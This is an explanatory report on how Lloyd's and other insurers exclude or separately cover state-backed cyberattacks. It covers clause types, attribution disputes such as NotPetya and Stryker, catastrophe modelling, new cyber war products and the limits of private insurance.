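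Lloyd's did not want type 4 cover in standard policies because it "sits outside our standard risk appetite". A syndicate that wanted to cover wartime attacks after 2024 had to do so expressly, for example in a separate product. Lloyd's also planned to make syndicates hold more capital if they offered cover beyond the literal terms of the 2022 bulletin, according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's to apply capital loads for additional cyber war exclusion carve-backs*.

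The association checks clauses against the types and publishes the results in *Cyber War Clauses* (2025). Its own No. 1 is type 1, No. 2 and No. 3 are type 2, and No. 4 is type 3. The only type 1 clauses on the list are the association's, while most clauses from individual insurers are type 3, including several from AIG and Zurich. This is a little surprising, because a commentator in Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* had expected the original No. 1 to suit many contracts and No. 4 to cause the most hesitation. But the list only shows which clauses companies wrote, and a simple clause can be popular without other insurers writing their own versions.

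Some type 3 clauses are more generous than the association's model. Several AIG clauses and one of Zurich's don't apply the impacted-state exclusion if the operation affects only the policyholder. This would matter most to a company that runs an essential service. An attack on a national electricity company could make its country an impacted state even if no other company was hit, and under the standard No. 4 clause the electricity company would then have no cover for its systems there.

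The clause type also affects what an outsider can learn from a premium. Under a type 1 clause, the insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of a state attack. With a type 3 clause, it still has to pay for many state attacks on individual companies, so it has some reason to care whether the client could resist one.

### A NotPetya-like attack under types 1, 2 and 3

Suppose a US manufacturer has an office in Ukraine, and malware like NotPetya causes $10 million of losses on computers in that office and $90 million on computers in the United States. The insurer can prove that Russia launched it, the policy limit is above $100 million, and we ignore the retention. The table shows what the insurer would pay under the association's 2023 clauses, using No. 3 for type 2.

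| What the attack does | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impairs neither country, and is not part of a war | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Makes Ukraine an impacted state, and is not part of a war | Nothing | Nothing | $90 million |
| Makes both countries impacted states, and is not part of a war | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Is part of a war | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

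Among these four cases, types 2 and 3 give different results only when the attack impairs Ukraine but not the United States and is not part of a war. The exception was written for this case, where it is worth $90 million to the manufacturer. The parties could still disagree about how to split the loss between the two countries. If an American factory stopped because it relied on a server in the Ukrainian office, they would have to decide whether the factory's lost income came from the effect on computers in Ukraine or in the United States.

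It isn't obvious which row describes the real NotPetya. The security lawyers who supported Merck's insurers argued that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014 and that NotPetya was part of it. If a court agreed, a company in Merck's position would get nothing under type 3, although most of its damaged computers were thousands of miles from the fighting. Under type 4, it would keep the $90 million of cover in the example. So the new clauses would not have prevented a dispute like Merck's, but the parties would have argued about whether the attack was "part of a war" instead of "hostile or warlike".

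An English ruling from 2026 may help insurers in such a dispute. The owner of the Nord Stream gas pipelines claimed €580 million after saboteurs destroyed them in September 2022. Its policy excluded damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of" war. As Mondaq's *Nord Stream Ruling Broadens The Reach Of War Exclusions* explains, the Commercial Court held that the war in Ukraine only had to be a significant cause of the loss, not the biggest one. The court found for the insurers even though nobody had established who blew up the pipelines.

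The 2021 model clauses use almost exactly the same words. The 2023 clauses are a little narrower because they apply "directly or indirectly" only to war itself and not to cyber operations. But an insurer could still argue that a cyberattack's damage arose indirectly from a war, and the exception for computers abroad would not help the policyholder. The policyholder's best answer is probably that the clause has a separate paragraph on wartime cyber operations, which would be pointless if the general words about war already included them all. The case was also about explosives on a pipeline, so it is uncertain how far a court would extend it to malware.

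### Why Lloyd's wanted the exclusion

The 2022 bulletin gave accumulation as the reason. Malicious code spreads easily and many companies depend on the same systems, so the losses from one attack could greatly exceed what the insurance market can absorb.

An example shows why this worries insurers even when the average loss is modest. Suppose a syndicate has 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the syndicate can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely have more than 20. If a single event would trigger all the policies together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the syndicate has a 99% chance of losing nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. With a target loss ratio of 60%, it collects about $167 million in premiums each year, so it would need roughly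 60 years of premiums to cover the $10 billion loss.

War exclusions have long served this purpose. Vitkowsky's *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023) traces the old standard clause, NMA 464, to the bombing of cities in Ethiopia and Spain in the 1930s, which showed property insurers that undeclared wars could cause them enormous combined losses. Lloyd's and the London market introduced the clause on 1 January 1938.

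The argument fits state attacks imperfectly. Lloyd's concedes in Y5433 that other causes can also produce systemic losses and that not every state-backed attack poses a systemic risk. It singles out states because they may want to disrupt another country's functioning, and so may design their attacks to cause widespread failure. That is reasonable for sabotage, but less so for espionage, where a state usually wants its victims to keep working and notice nothing. A type 1 clause excludes both. None of the model clauses would exclude a criminal's worm that caused as much damage as NotPetya, which is hard to justify if the size of the loss is what matters.

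### Objections from policyholders and the market

The law firm Anderson Kill objected in *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) that Lloyd's was trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. But Marsh, which also works for policyholders, said the bulletin restated the existing ban on covering war and clarified that a purely digital attack by one state on another can do as much harm as a physical one.

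Which of them is right depends on what the old exclusion meant. If it required military action, the new minimum is clearly broader, because it can apply in peacetime. If it covered any hostile act by a government, as Merck's insurers claimed, a type 3 clause gives policyholders more cover than before. The New Jersey appeal court later held that the old exclusion required military action, so Anderson Kill has the stronger case in that state, at least for policies that move from the old wording to the new.

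Another objection was that the rule could lead to more disputes, because it is hard to determine whether a state was behind an attack. Today's General Counsel reports that some observers expected this, although Lloyd's said that robust wordings would reduce disputes. Simmons & Simmons still called the new wordings "largely untested" in 2026. The Lloyd's Market Association confirms only that a clause complied with the Lloyd's rules when it was submitted. It doesn't advise on whether the clause will be effective, which depends partly on the governing law.

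According to DAC Beachcroft, some syndicates also complained that the restrictions made them uncompetitive because insurers elsewhere did not have to follow them. A customer who disliked the exclusion could in principle buy from one of those insurers.

### Did insurers outside Lloyd's follow?

Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) warned that Lloyd's policies might become inconsistent with others, but noted that Munich Re supported the exclusion. Chubb, AXA XL, AIG and Zurich have all had wordings assessed under the Lloyd's types, and Zurich's include versions for the US market. This suggests that large insurers wanted clauses they could use inside and outside Lloyd's, though it doesn't show how many of their policies contain them.

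Simmons & Simmons, however, wrote in March 2026 that many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still had war exclusions identical or close to NMA 464. They give no figures, so "many" could mean a small minority or most of the market. Still, an outsider can't assume that a cyber policy has a modern exclusion. If it has the old one, the insurer may have to pay for a much wider range of state attacks, depending on how a court reads the 1938 wording.

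Lloyd's has some influence over other insurers because they share risks with its syndicates. Several insurers may each take a percentage of a large policy, with one leading on the wording and the others following. DAC Beachcroft point out that the rules therefore matter even when an outside company leads the policy, if any of the followers are Lloyd's syndicates.

Reinsurance may matter even more, since insurers pass on much of their cyber business. From January 2025, Lloyd's syndicates could no longer support new or renewed reinsurance treaties for portfolios with type 7 clauses. A policy that relies on NMA 464 alone would presumably count as type 7. An insurer outside Lloyd's can keep using that clause, but it would have to buy its reinsurance elsewhere.

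### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The full ban on type 4 clauses, for both new policies and renewals, took effect on 1 January 2025. In August 2026 the association still listed the same seven types with the same restrictions. Adler reports in *LMA mulls renaming 'cancelling' war risk cover, tightening definition of war* (2026) that the association has also been trying to tighten the definition of war as "grey zone" conflict increases, but that effort concerns insurance against war risks generally.

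The main development has been the growth of separate cover for attacks that standard policies exclude. On 28 July 2026, Lloyd's published *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes*, which creates a new code, WY, for policies that expressly cover cyber war. Syndicates will use it for business from 2027. Lloyd's says it will not approve the code to bring back types 4, 6 or 7, so the cover has to be explicit.

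By then, Lloyd's had approved a cyber war wording from the insurers Antares and Canopius for American power, water and gas companies, which are the most likely to lose cover under an impacted-state exclusion (Musselwhite, *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers*, 2026). The policy caps total payouts for each client and for the whole scheme, which limits the risk of accumulated losses that led Lloyd's to require the exclusion.

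## Who decides whether a state was behind an attack?

An insurer that relies on an exclusion for state-backed attacks has to show that a state was responsible. Determining who was behind an attack is called attribution, and the London market's model clauses do not appoint anyone to do it. If the insurer and the policyholder disagree, a court or an arbitrator has to decide, often years after the attack.

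### The 2021 and 2023 attribution clauses

Under the 2021 clauses, the "primary but not exclusive factor" was whether the government of the country containing the affected computers had blamed another state. The Lloyd's Market Association expressly included that government's intelligence and security services. If the government took an unreasonable time, said nothing or said it could not tell, the insurer had to use other evidence to prove that a state was behind the attack.

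While waiting for the government to say who was responsible, the insurer could rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference that a state was behind the attack, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". An insurer therefore needed less evidence to withhold payment than to refuse the claim permanently. Light, Bloch and colleagues object in *Insurance in a time of (cyber) war* that the clauses did not define a reasonable period, so an insurer could delay payment for a long time based on an inference.

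Vitkowsky says the attribution provisions were the most controversial part of the 2021 clauses. The Lloyd's Market Association replaced each clause in January 2023 with an "A" version and a "B" version. The "A" versions drop the ban on payment. Instead, the insurer and the policyholder "will consider such objectively reasonable evidence that is available to them", which may include an official attribution by the government of the country where the computers are. The association no longer gives that government's view priority over other evidence.

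The 2023 text is fairer to policyholders but less useful for settling a disagreement. Both sides have to consider the evidence, and nothing in the clause covers what happens if they reach different conclusions. The text also leaves out the reference to intelligence services. Clifford Chance consider it unclear whether an intelligence agency's statement would count as the government's, or what would happen if two agencies contradicted each other. They doubt that the clauses provide the "robust basis" for attribution that Lloyd's requires.

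Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* directs the parties to the government of the impacted state instead. If malware like NotPetya crippled Ukraine and also damaged computers in New Jersey, the parties would look to the US government's view under the association's clause and to the Ukrainian government's view under Munich Re's. Ukraine might know more about the attack, but it would also have a stronger motive to blame Russia.

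The "B" versions have the same exclusions as the "A" versions but no attribution paragraph, as the Lloyd's Market Association's text of No. 4 shows. They do not meet the Lloyd's requirements on their own. Vitkowsky explains that Lloyd's will consider them if the policy resolves attribution another way, or if the insurer has a robust reason for not needing to.

### What the insurer has to prove

The insurer bears the burden of proof under all three versions. This is explicit in the 2021 and "A" clauses. The "B" clauses omit it, but courts generally make an insurer prove that an exclusion applies, as the New Jersey judges did in the Merck case.

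In a civil court, a party usually has to show that something is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in the United States. It is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an insurer can win even if there is considerable doubt about whether a state was behind the attack.

The insurer still has to prove several things. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a particular group carried out an attack and, if it did, a 60% chance that a state directed it. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is only 48%. Courts don't usually do this arithmetic, and they differ in how they combine uncertain facts, but a policyholder's lawyer can dispute either step. Under most of the clauses, the insurer also has to prove that the attack was linked to a war or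 seriously harmed a country.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. That assessment would easily meet the civil standard of proof if a judge accepted it. But intelligence agencies rarely want to reveal their sources in a commercial lawsuit, so the insurer may have little more than a press statement and a report from its own consultant. The courts in the Merck case never had to decide whether such evidence was good enough.

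The attack may also destroy some of the evidence. Insurance Business' *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* cites an analysis that found wiper attacks, which erase data, cost far more than typical ransomware incidents, partly because lost forensic evidence complicates the investigation.

### Governments are slow and victims need money quickly

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. The White House blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, 233 days later, and Australia followed the next day. Britain also blamed Russia that month.

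A company whose computers have stopped working needs money in the first few days to pay investigators, replace equipment and pay its staff while it has little or no revenue. If it has $15 million in cash and loses $1 million a day, it runs out after 15 days. If official attribution took as long as it did for NotPetya, it would come 218 days after the company ran out of cash.

Simmons & Simmons describe a partial solution in which an insurer may pay the immediate costs of responding to the attack and send in its own experts, while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. This pays for the investigators, but lost income is often much larger, and the company still can't count on recovering it. Light and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance whether they would spend money without the insurer's approval, and to consider how a delay would affect a decision to pay a ransom.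 Denny LeCompte, a security executive who was at SolarWinds during its breach, told TechTarget that companies make "seven-figure decisions in real time" and learn whether they are covered much later, if ever.

Light and colleagues say that governments rarely state clearly who was behind an attack, and generally do so only when national security is at stake. Clifford Chance adds that a government may know who was responsible but keep quiet for diplomatic or military reasons. It might even consider that blaming a foreign state could leave its own companies without insurance cover. A government could also accuse a rival on weak evidence for political reasons.

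### Criminals who work for a state

Even if everyone agrees on who carried out an attack, they may disagree about whether the attackers were working for a state. The insurer's task became harder in 2023, when a test of state direction or control replaced the looser "on behalf of" test. The table gives the most natural reading of each version, although a court could read them differently.

| Who carried out the attack | 2021 wording | 2023 wording |
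| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence officers following orders | State operation | State operation |
| Contractors whom a state hired for the attack | State operation | State operation |
| Volunteers who attack a state's enemies without instructions | Arguable | Probably not a state operation |
| Criminals whom a state tolerates but does not instruct | Probably not a state operation | Not a state operation |
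| Hackers who work for a state but are stealing for themselves | Probably not a state operation | Probably not a state operation |

Volunteer groups are a practical problem for insurers. Vitkowsky notes that many groups in the war between Russia and Ukraine are clearly acting on behalf of one side in the ordinary sense, but some deny that Russia controls them and call themselves patriotic citizens. An insurer with a 2023 clause would have to disprove the denial.

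People who work for a state can also commit crimes of their own. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, from August 2026, describes hackers who broke into American energy, defence, healthcare and financial companies. It says Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security directed the group, but some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. In 2023, one member took over a Bitcoin wallet worth more than $30,000, and in 2025, two others stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company.

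Simmons & Simmons suggest it may be easier to show that a group has state backing than to examine each attack separately. That is probably true, but the exclusion depends on whether the state was behind the particular operation. If the hackers the Treasury described stole from an American bank, proof that they worked for the ministry would not show whether they stole for the ministry or for themselves.

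The requirement also means that an insurer has to pay if a state hides its role so well that the insurer can't prove the exclusion applies. The most capable states are probably the best at hiding, so an insurer could pay for some of the attacks it most wanted to exclude, though only if the victims noticed them.

### The attack on Stryker

The available evidence about an attack can change quickly, as it did after the attack on the medical technology company Stryker on 11 March 2026. Five days later, Stryker (2026) told customers that the attacker had wiped the company's internal systems using Microsoft Intune, a legitimate tool for managing a company's devices. Laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers stopped working. The company said the incident was not a ransomware attack and affected only its internal Microsoft systems.

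The group Handala claimed responsibility for the attack on Stryker and said it had forced offices in 79 countries offline. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported on the day of the attack that neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was behind it.

Eight days later, on 19 March, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. It said the ministry had used a Handala site to "claim credit" for a destructive attack on an American medical technology company, which it did not name. The FBI had linked the four sites through similar methods, shared leak sites and Iranian internet addresses.

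The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* identifies the company as Stryker and gives Handala's figure of 200,000 wiped devices as fact. Stryker used more careful wording, thanking the government for seizing sites linked to the "purported threat actors", according to Knobbe Martens' *Stryker provides update after cyberattack*.

This is strong evidence of Iranian involvement, but it would not automatically win a case for an insurer. The announcement was mainly about who controlled the websites, and a group can claim credit for an attack that someone else carried out. The government made its allegations to obtain a seizure warrant, which requires only probable cause, a lower standard than an insurer would have to meet. Still, the Justice Department described the attacks that Handala claimed as "hacks conducted by the group", so Stryker would have struggled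 to argue that Iran was not involved.

If Stryker's policy had included one of the association's 2023 clauses, the result would have depended heavily on which one. Under No. 1, the insurer would have had to prove only that Iran carried out, directed or controlled the attack. Under No. 4, it would also have had to prove that the attack was part of a war or caused major harm to a country.

The insurer's better argument under No. 4 would be that the attack was part of a war. The conflict between the United States and Iran had begun on 28 February, eleven days before the attack. A resilience specialist quoted by Insurance Business thought that Stryker's ties to the defence sector might have made it a target. Stryker could reply that Handala described the attack as retaliation for cyberattacks, and that wiping a medical company's laptops did not help Iran's armed forces. If the insurer won, Stryker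 would also lose cover for its computers in Ireland and India, because the exception for computers abroad does not apply to operations that are part of a war.

The insurer would find it harder to prove major harm to the United States. According to the court documents reported by The Record, the attack interfered with emergency care in some Maryland hospitals, where clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions. Health care is an essential service under the clause, but disruption at some hospitals in one state probably does not count as major harm to the whole country.

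No insurer seems likely to test these arguments under a cyber policy, because Stryker apparently didn't have one, although one specialist had told TechTarget that "all eyes" were on what its cyber insurer would decide. Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026) says the company "does not appear to have a cyber insurance policy in place". DCOD (2026), a French-language security news site, reports that Stryker was self-insured, meaning it bore such losses itself. It also reports that the attack disrupted Stryker's orders and manufacturing for three weeks.

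A dispute could still arise under another policy. Kate Repko, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, said that property, general liability or directors' and officers' insurance might cover some of the costs, including those of the proposed class actions against Stryker.

Stryker could afford to go without an insurance payment. MassDevice (2026) reports that the attack materially affected the company's first-quarter results, but that Stryker did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast. A smaller company might not survive three weeks of disruption without an insurance payment.

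### Have insurers used the new clauses to refuse a claim?

No insurer is known to have refused a claim under the new clauses, nor any court to have applied them. Simmons & Simmons cite no examples of either in their March 2026 review, though they expect disputes.

Insurers may still have used the clauses. A company whose claim fails may prefer to settle or arbitrate in private, partly to avoid publicity about the attack. Court cases are also slow. Merck's first ruling came almost four and a half years after NotPetya. The Lloyd's rule applied only to policies from 31 March 2023, so a lawsuit over an attack in late 2023 could easily still be waiting for its first decision.

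### Both sides have money riding on the answer

Under a broad exclusion like the Lloyd's Market Association's No. 1, a finding that a state was responsible can mean the insurer owes nothing. On a $100 million claim, raising the chance of such a finding by 10 percentage points saves the insurer $10 million on average and costs the policyholder the same amount. Both can therefore justify spending a lot on experts who support their side.

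In the Merck dispute, for example, each side gave the account of who was behind NotPetya that would save it money, though neither was necessarily dishonest.

The policyholder also controls much of the evidence, because the attack happened on its computers. It needs to know how the attackers got in so that it can keep them out, but it has little financial reason to establish that they worked for a government. The experts the insurer sends to help with recovery might find evidence that the policy doesn't cover the attack. A well-advised company would cooperate as far as the policy requires and be careful about volunteering more.

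Narrower exclusions reduce the conflict. Under No. 4, an attack that harmed only one company and had nothing to do with a war would usually remain covered whoever was behind it, so the insurer and the policyholder would not need to argue about who the attacker was. They would still have to argue about it after a major attack, when the losses are largest and a reliable public finding would be most useful. If they settled, as Merck and Mondelez did with their insurers, there might be no finding.

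## Can insurers put a price on state-backed attacks?

An insurer that covers state-backed attacks has to estimate how likely a state is to breach each client and how much it would owe if one attack hit many clients at once. Better defences lower a client's chance of a breach, but one client can do little about the combined bill, which is the main reason insurers exclude the largest state attacks. A few insurers have sold separate cover for these attacks since 2025. This cover has low limits, and the insurers' public descriptions of it focus more on capping their losses than on inspecting the buyer's network.

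### What a shared event does to the price

The syndicate described earlier has 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. It loses an average of $100 million a year whether the losses are independent or shared, but the two cases require very different amounts of capital.

European regulators make insurers hold enough money to pay claims in a one-in-200 year, according to Lawfare's *Insurers Stake Out Their Ground for Covering State Cyber Attacks*. Such a year brings about 19 losses, totaling $190 million, if the losses are independent, but $10 billion in losses if one event hits every client. Premiums should cover losses in an average year, so the syndicate needs extra capital of $90 million in the first case and $9.9 billion in the second. Investors expect a return on that capital, assumed in the table to be 8% a year.

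| Per policy | Independent losses | One shared event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra capital | $90,000 | $9.9 million |
| Return on that capital | $7,200 | $792,000 |
| Premium before expenses | $107,200 | $892,000 |

Each client has a 1% chance of a loss in both columns. An outsider who divided the $892,000 premium by the $10 million limit would get nearly 9% and badly misjudge the client's security.

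Lawfare argues that the main obstacle is uncertainty about the losses, not necessarily their size. Insurers sell billions of dollars of windstorm cover on the US East Coast because they trust their estimates of how often severe storms occur. In the example, a shared event with a 0.4% yearly chance would be rarer than one in 200, so the rule, taken literally, would require no capital for it. At 0.6%, the rule would require $10 billion. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophic state attack that precisely.

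Reinsurers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they take a share of many insurers' portfolios. Insurance Insider's *War exclusions debate to dominate 1.1 cyber treaty renewals* reported that Munich Re was prepared to leave reinsurance treaties whose underlying exposure didn't suit it. Primary insurers therefore had reason to worry that they would promise clients more than their reinsurers would cover.

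### How catastrophe models work

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate these combined losses. A typical model works in four steps:

1. It starts with a catalogue of possible events, such as a cloud outage or self-spreading malware, and gives each one a yearly probability.
2. It works out which clients each event would hit, from data on the software and suppliers they use.
3. It estimates how long each client would be down and what that would cost.
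4. It applies each policy's retention, limit and exclusions, then adds up what the insurer owes.

Simulating many years produces a curve that shows, for example, the loss the insurer should expect to exceed once in 200 years.

Suppose an attack disables a cloud provider that 300 of an insurer's clients rely on. Each client loses $200,000 a day, and the policies pay for four days. The insurer owes 300 × 4 × $200,000, or $240 million. If the number of clients, the number of days and the daily loss were all twice as high, it would owe $1.92 billion, and if all three were half as high, it would owe $30 million. Errors of a factor of two in three inputs can therefore produce estimates 64 times apart, and the insurer must still estimate how likely the attack is.

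Data on who depends on whom are improving, and the dependence is heavily concentrated. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024. Data on large losses are much scarcer. Uddagiri, in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, writes that 2025 did not produce a true systemic event, although a cyberattack that September halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost at about £1.9 billion, the highest for any cyber event in British history. Moody's has an interest in stressing such risks because it sells its model to insurers, so its statement that 2025 had no true systemic event is more believable.

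Even past losses are hard to measure. The same centre treated the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods as a single event and estimated its cost to the economy at between £270 million and £440 million. An insurer would still have to work out how much of that was insured.

Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re have built a shared model of catastrophic malware that is free for the industry to use. The latest version adds losses that reach a firm through its suppliers, according to Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken*. Users can enter their own assumptions, which is sensible when the evidence is this weak, but it means two insurers could use the same model on the same clients and get very different answers.

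Lloyd's also makes its syndicates test themselves against set disaster scenarios. In a presentation to a US Treasury committee, Lloyd's (2022) listed four cyber scenarios: Business Blackout, Ransomware Contagion, Cloud Cascade and Major Data Breach. The names describe what goes wrong rather than who causes it. An insurer that excludes some state attacks must also estimate how much of each scenario's loss would come from states and pass the exclusion's threshold. That depends on the intentions of a few governments, and the record of past attacks is far too short to infer them from.

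### The cover now on sale

The table compares three products, as described by Markel (2025), by Canopius' *Cyber War Insurance* and, for Antares, by Musselwhite.

| | Markel, May 2025 | Canopius, April 2026 | Antares, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it pays for | Indirect losses from an act of war | State-sponsored or state-aligned attacks that are part of a physical war or cause widespread disruption across a country | Losses from hostile state and state-backed action |
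| Who may buy | Large companies that already have a cyber policy | Companies whose lead primary cyber insurer is Canopius | US operators of essential services, such as power, water and gas |
| Most it pays one client | $5 million | $10 million | A set amount, not announced |

Neither Canopius nor the Antares announcement gives a price. The market is very new. The broker Miller placed the first policy under Canopius's open market programme in June 2026, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Miller places first affirmative cyber war policy*.

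Markel's product is for companies that suffer collateral damage from a war. According to Insurance Journal, the product can replace some or all of the cover a client loses when its insurer moves from a type 4 exclusion to a stricter one, even if the client's existing policy is from another insurer. Canopius's trigger is close to the minimum that Lloyd's requires standard policies to exclude, so its cover fills roughly the gap that the rule created. Quietly copying one company's files in peacetime would not meet that trigger, so the victim would have to rely on its ordinary policy, if that covered state attacks at all.

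More cyber war cover may follow in 2027. Sky News Arabia's *ميونيخ ري تستعد لتغطية مخاطر الحروب السيبرانية*, citing unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters' insurance service, says that Munich Re plans to offer up to several million pounds per client from 1 January. Munich Re declined to comment. The insurer Brit plans a consortium with up to $100 million of capacity, but it is unclear whether that is per client or in total. Even the largest cyber war plan is therefore smaller than the consortium Brit already leads for ordinary cyber cover, which offers up to $200 million.

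### Does separate cover avoid arguments about who did it?

Antares is only partly right that expressly covering state attacks makes a dispute over attribution less likely to decide whether a client gets paid. Such cover moves the burden of proof from the insurer to the client, who normally has to show that the attack qualifies. Antares' own underwriter calls attribution "a requirement for war cover to respond".

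A client that buys both policies from the same insurer is in a better position, because one of them should pay out regardless of who was responsible. This may be partly why Canopius insists on leading the ordinary policy too. But the policies' limits may differ. Suppose a company has $100 million of ordinary cover and $10 million of cyber war cover, and loses $60 million in an attack that cripples its country. It recovers $60 million if criminals were responsible and $10 million if a state was, so $50 million still depends on who was responsible.

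### Caps or inspections?

Canopius considers each buyer individually and says that also providing the buyer's ordinary policy lets its underwriters "assess exposure holistically". They would already have the buyer's application form for that policy, and may ask for more information. But "exposure" could mean the buyer's industry and the countries it operates in as much as its defences. The product page mentions no test of whether the buyer could resist an attack by a state.

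The caps are much more definite. Canopius (2026) says it is selling the cover "on a limited basis". Markel has set aside a fixed total for its product, and Antares also caps its total payments. The Lloyd's Market Association encourages insurers that keep some wartime cover in a standard policy to "monitor and manage the limits offered".

A cap on total payments across the scheme protects the insurer at the buyers' expense, and it makes the cover least reliable when an attack hits many clients at once, which is the kind of event the cover exists for. Suppose an insurer sells 50 policies with $10 million limits but caps total payments at $100 million. If one attack leads every client to claim the full limit, the claims come to $500 million, and each client gets $2 million if they share the money equally.

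The cap also gives the insurer less reason to examine defences, because its worst possible loss is $100 million however good or bad the 50 clients' security is. Inspections still have some value, since clients with better security make a bad year less likely, but the insurer can survive without them.

### How marine insurers price war

Insurers have covered ships against war for centuries, so state violence can sometimes be insured. A shipowner usually buys war cover for the year and pays an additional premium to enter waters that the London market lists as dangerous. At a rate of 0.5%, the additional premium for a $100 million ship is $500,000 per visit. If another ship is attacked the following week, the insurer can quote 1%, or $1 million, for the next voyage.

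The standard London clauses for ships also let the insurer cancel at seven days' notice, and insurers often agree to shorter periods when tensions rise. Cover ends automatically if war breaks out between any two of the UK, the US, France, Russia and China. So marine insurers cover regional wars but exclude a war between major powers, which could sink ships around the world at once.

New capacity can appear quickly. Lloyd's *Launch of new marine war risk consortium to support Strait of Hormuz* (June 2026) announced separate cover of up to $200 million each for damage to a ship and for its owner's liabilities. Each limit is 20 times Canopius's highest limit for cyber war. Insurance Insider's *Miller launches Lloyd’s-backed Black Sea war risk coverage with enhanced data* describes an earlier product for grain ships in the Black Sea that used maritime data to support its pricing.

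The same approach is hard to apply to cyberattacks for three reasons. An insurer can count the ships in a strait and add up their values, but malware aimed at Ukraine can reach New Jersey in minutes. A captain can turn back when the price rises, but a company can't stay offline until a crisis ends. And a voyage lasts days, while an insurer selling a year of cyber war cover has to guess what world politics will look like 12 months ahead. It could add a clause letting it cancel at short notice, but buyers would then lose their cover just when they needed it.

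Insurance Day reports that Munich Re made a similar argument against wording that covers collateral war damage in ordinary cyber policies. Property insurers usually exclude such damage, even though buildings' fixed locations make the losses easier to manage. Munich Re warned that the wording would create unmanageable exposures if it became common in cyber insurance. Its reported plan for 2027 doesn't necessarily contradict this, since an insurer can count and limit a few separate policies much more easily than coverage included in thousands of standard ones.

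### Is the risk too big for private insurers?

Christopher Burgess, Markel's director of cyber, thinks the market has been too worried about cyber war, according to Insurance Day's *Cyber insurers 'overly concerned' about war*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the market's results give his view some support. In 2026, after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, Uddagiri still described the cyber insurance market's recent profitability as strong. However, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a rare event, and nobody has yet seen a state carry out a major attack on the power or cloud systems of a rich country it was fighting.

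Swiss Re takes the opposite view. In a study with the London School of Economics, published in September 2026, it says that extreme cyber accumulation and similar systemic risks "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity". Hinton reports that the study examined the risk disclosures of 91 large US companies and that 98% of them named cyberattacks. That shows the concern is widespread, but it doesn't measure how large a loss insurers could bear. If "extreme" means too big for private insurers, the claim is true but doesn't give a dollar figure at which the public should step in. As a reinsurer, Swiss Re would also benefit if governments took on the largest losses.

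Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, because the $10 billion event in the example would use up more than 60% of a year's worldwide cyber premiums even though it involved only 1,000 policies. Pain and Romanosky likewise conclude that some cyber risks are uninsurable because the possible losses are too large or too uncertain. Burgess and Swiss Re can both be right, because a $5 million policy with a fixed total behind it is a very different commitment from covering a whole economy.

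### Investors and catastrophe bonds

Swiss Re wants governments, insurers and investors to share the largest losses. Insurers already pass some risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest on these bonds, but lose some or all of the money they put up if a specified disaster costs the insurer more than an agreed amount.

Many such bonds depend on the claims that the insurer itself pays. A claim the insurer refuses doesn't count towards the agreed amount, so the exclusions in its policies also protect the investors. If every policy behind a bond has a type 1 clause, the investors bear the cost of state attacks only when the insurer can't prove that a state was responsible. An insurer that started selling cyber war cover would have to check that those claims counted under its bond, since a bond can have its own war exclusion. So the existence of cyber catastrophe bonds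 isn't evidence that investors have priced state attacks.

Reinsurers have tried to define more clearly which events they cover. Life Insurance International's *Ariel Re forms cyber risk consortium with Hiscox Re & ILS* describes a consortium that offers insurers up to $50 million per programme for defined events, such as software or supply chain failures. Clear definitions make cover easier to sell, but they don't help insurers estimate how likely those events are.

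Investors also like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. But a cyber war might cause them to lose money on their bonds and shares together. Swiss Re warns that attacks on critical infrastructure could make a crisis much worse if markets are already under stress. Investors would presumably want a higher return for taking that risk.

### A government backstop

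A backstop is a government's promise to pay part of insurers' losses from a catastrophe. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it is poorly suited to state cyberattacks. *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) explains that the backstop applies only if the Treasury certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, which must be violent or coercive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly pointed out that a state could cause catastrophic economic damage by attacking a utility or pipeline without meeting that test.

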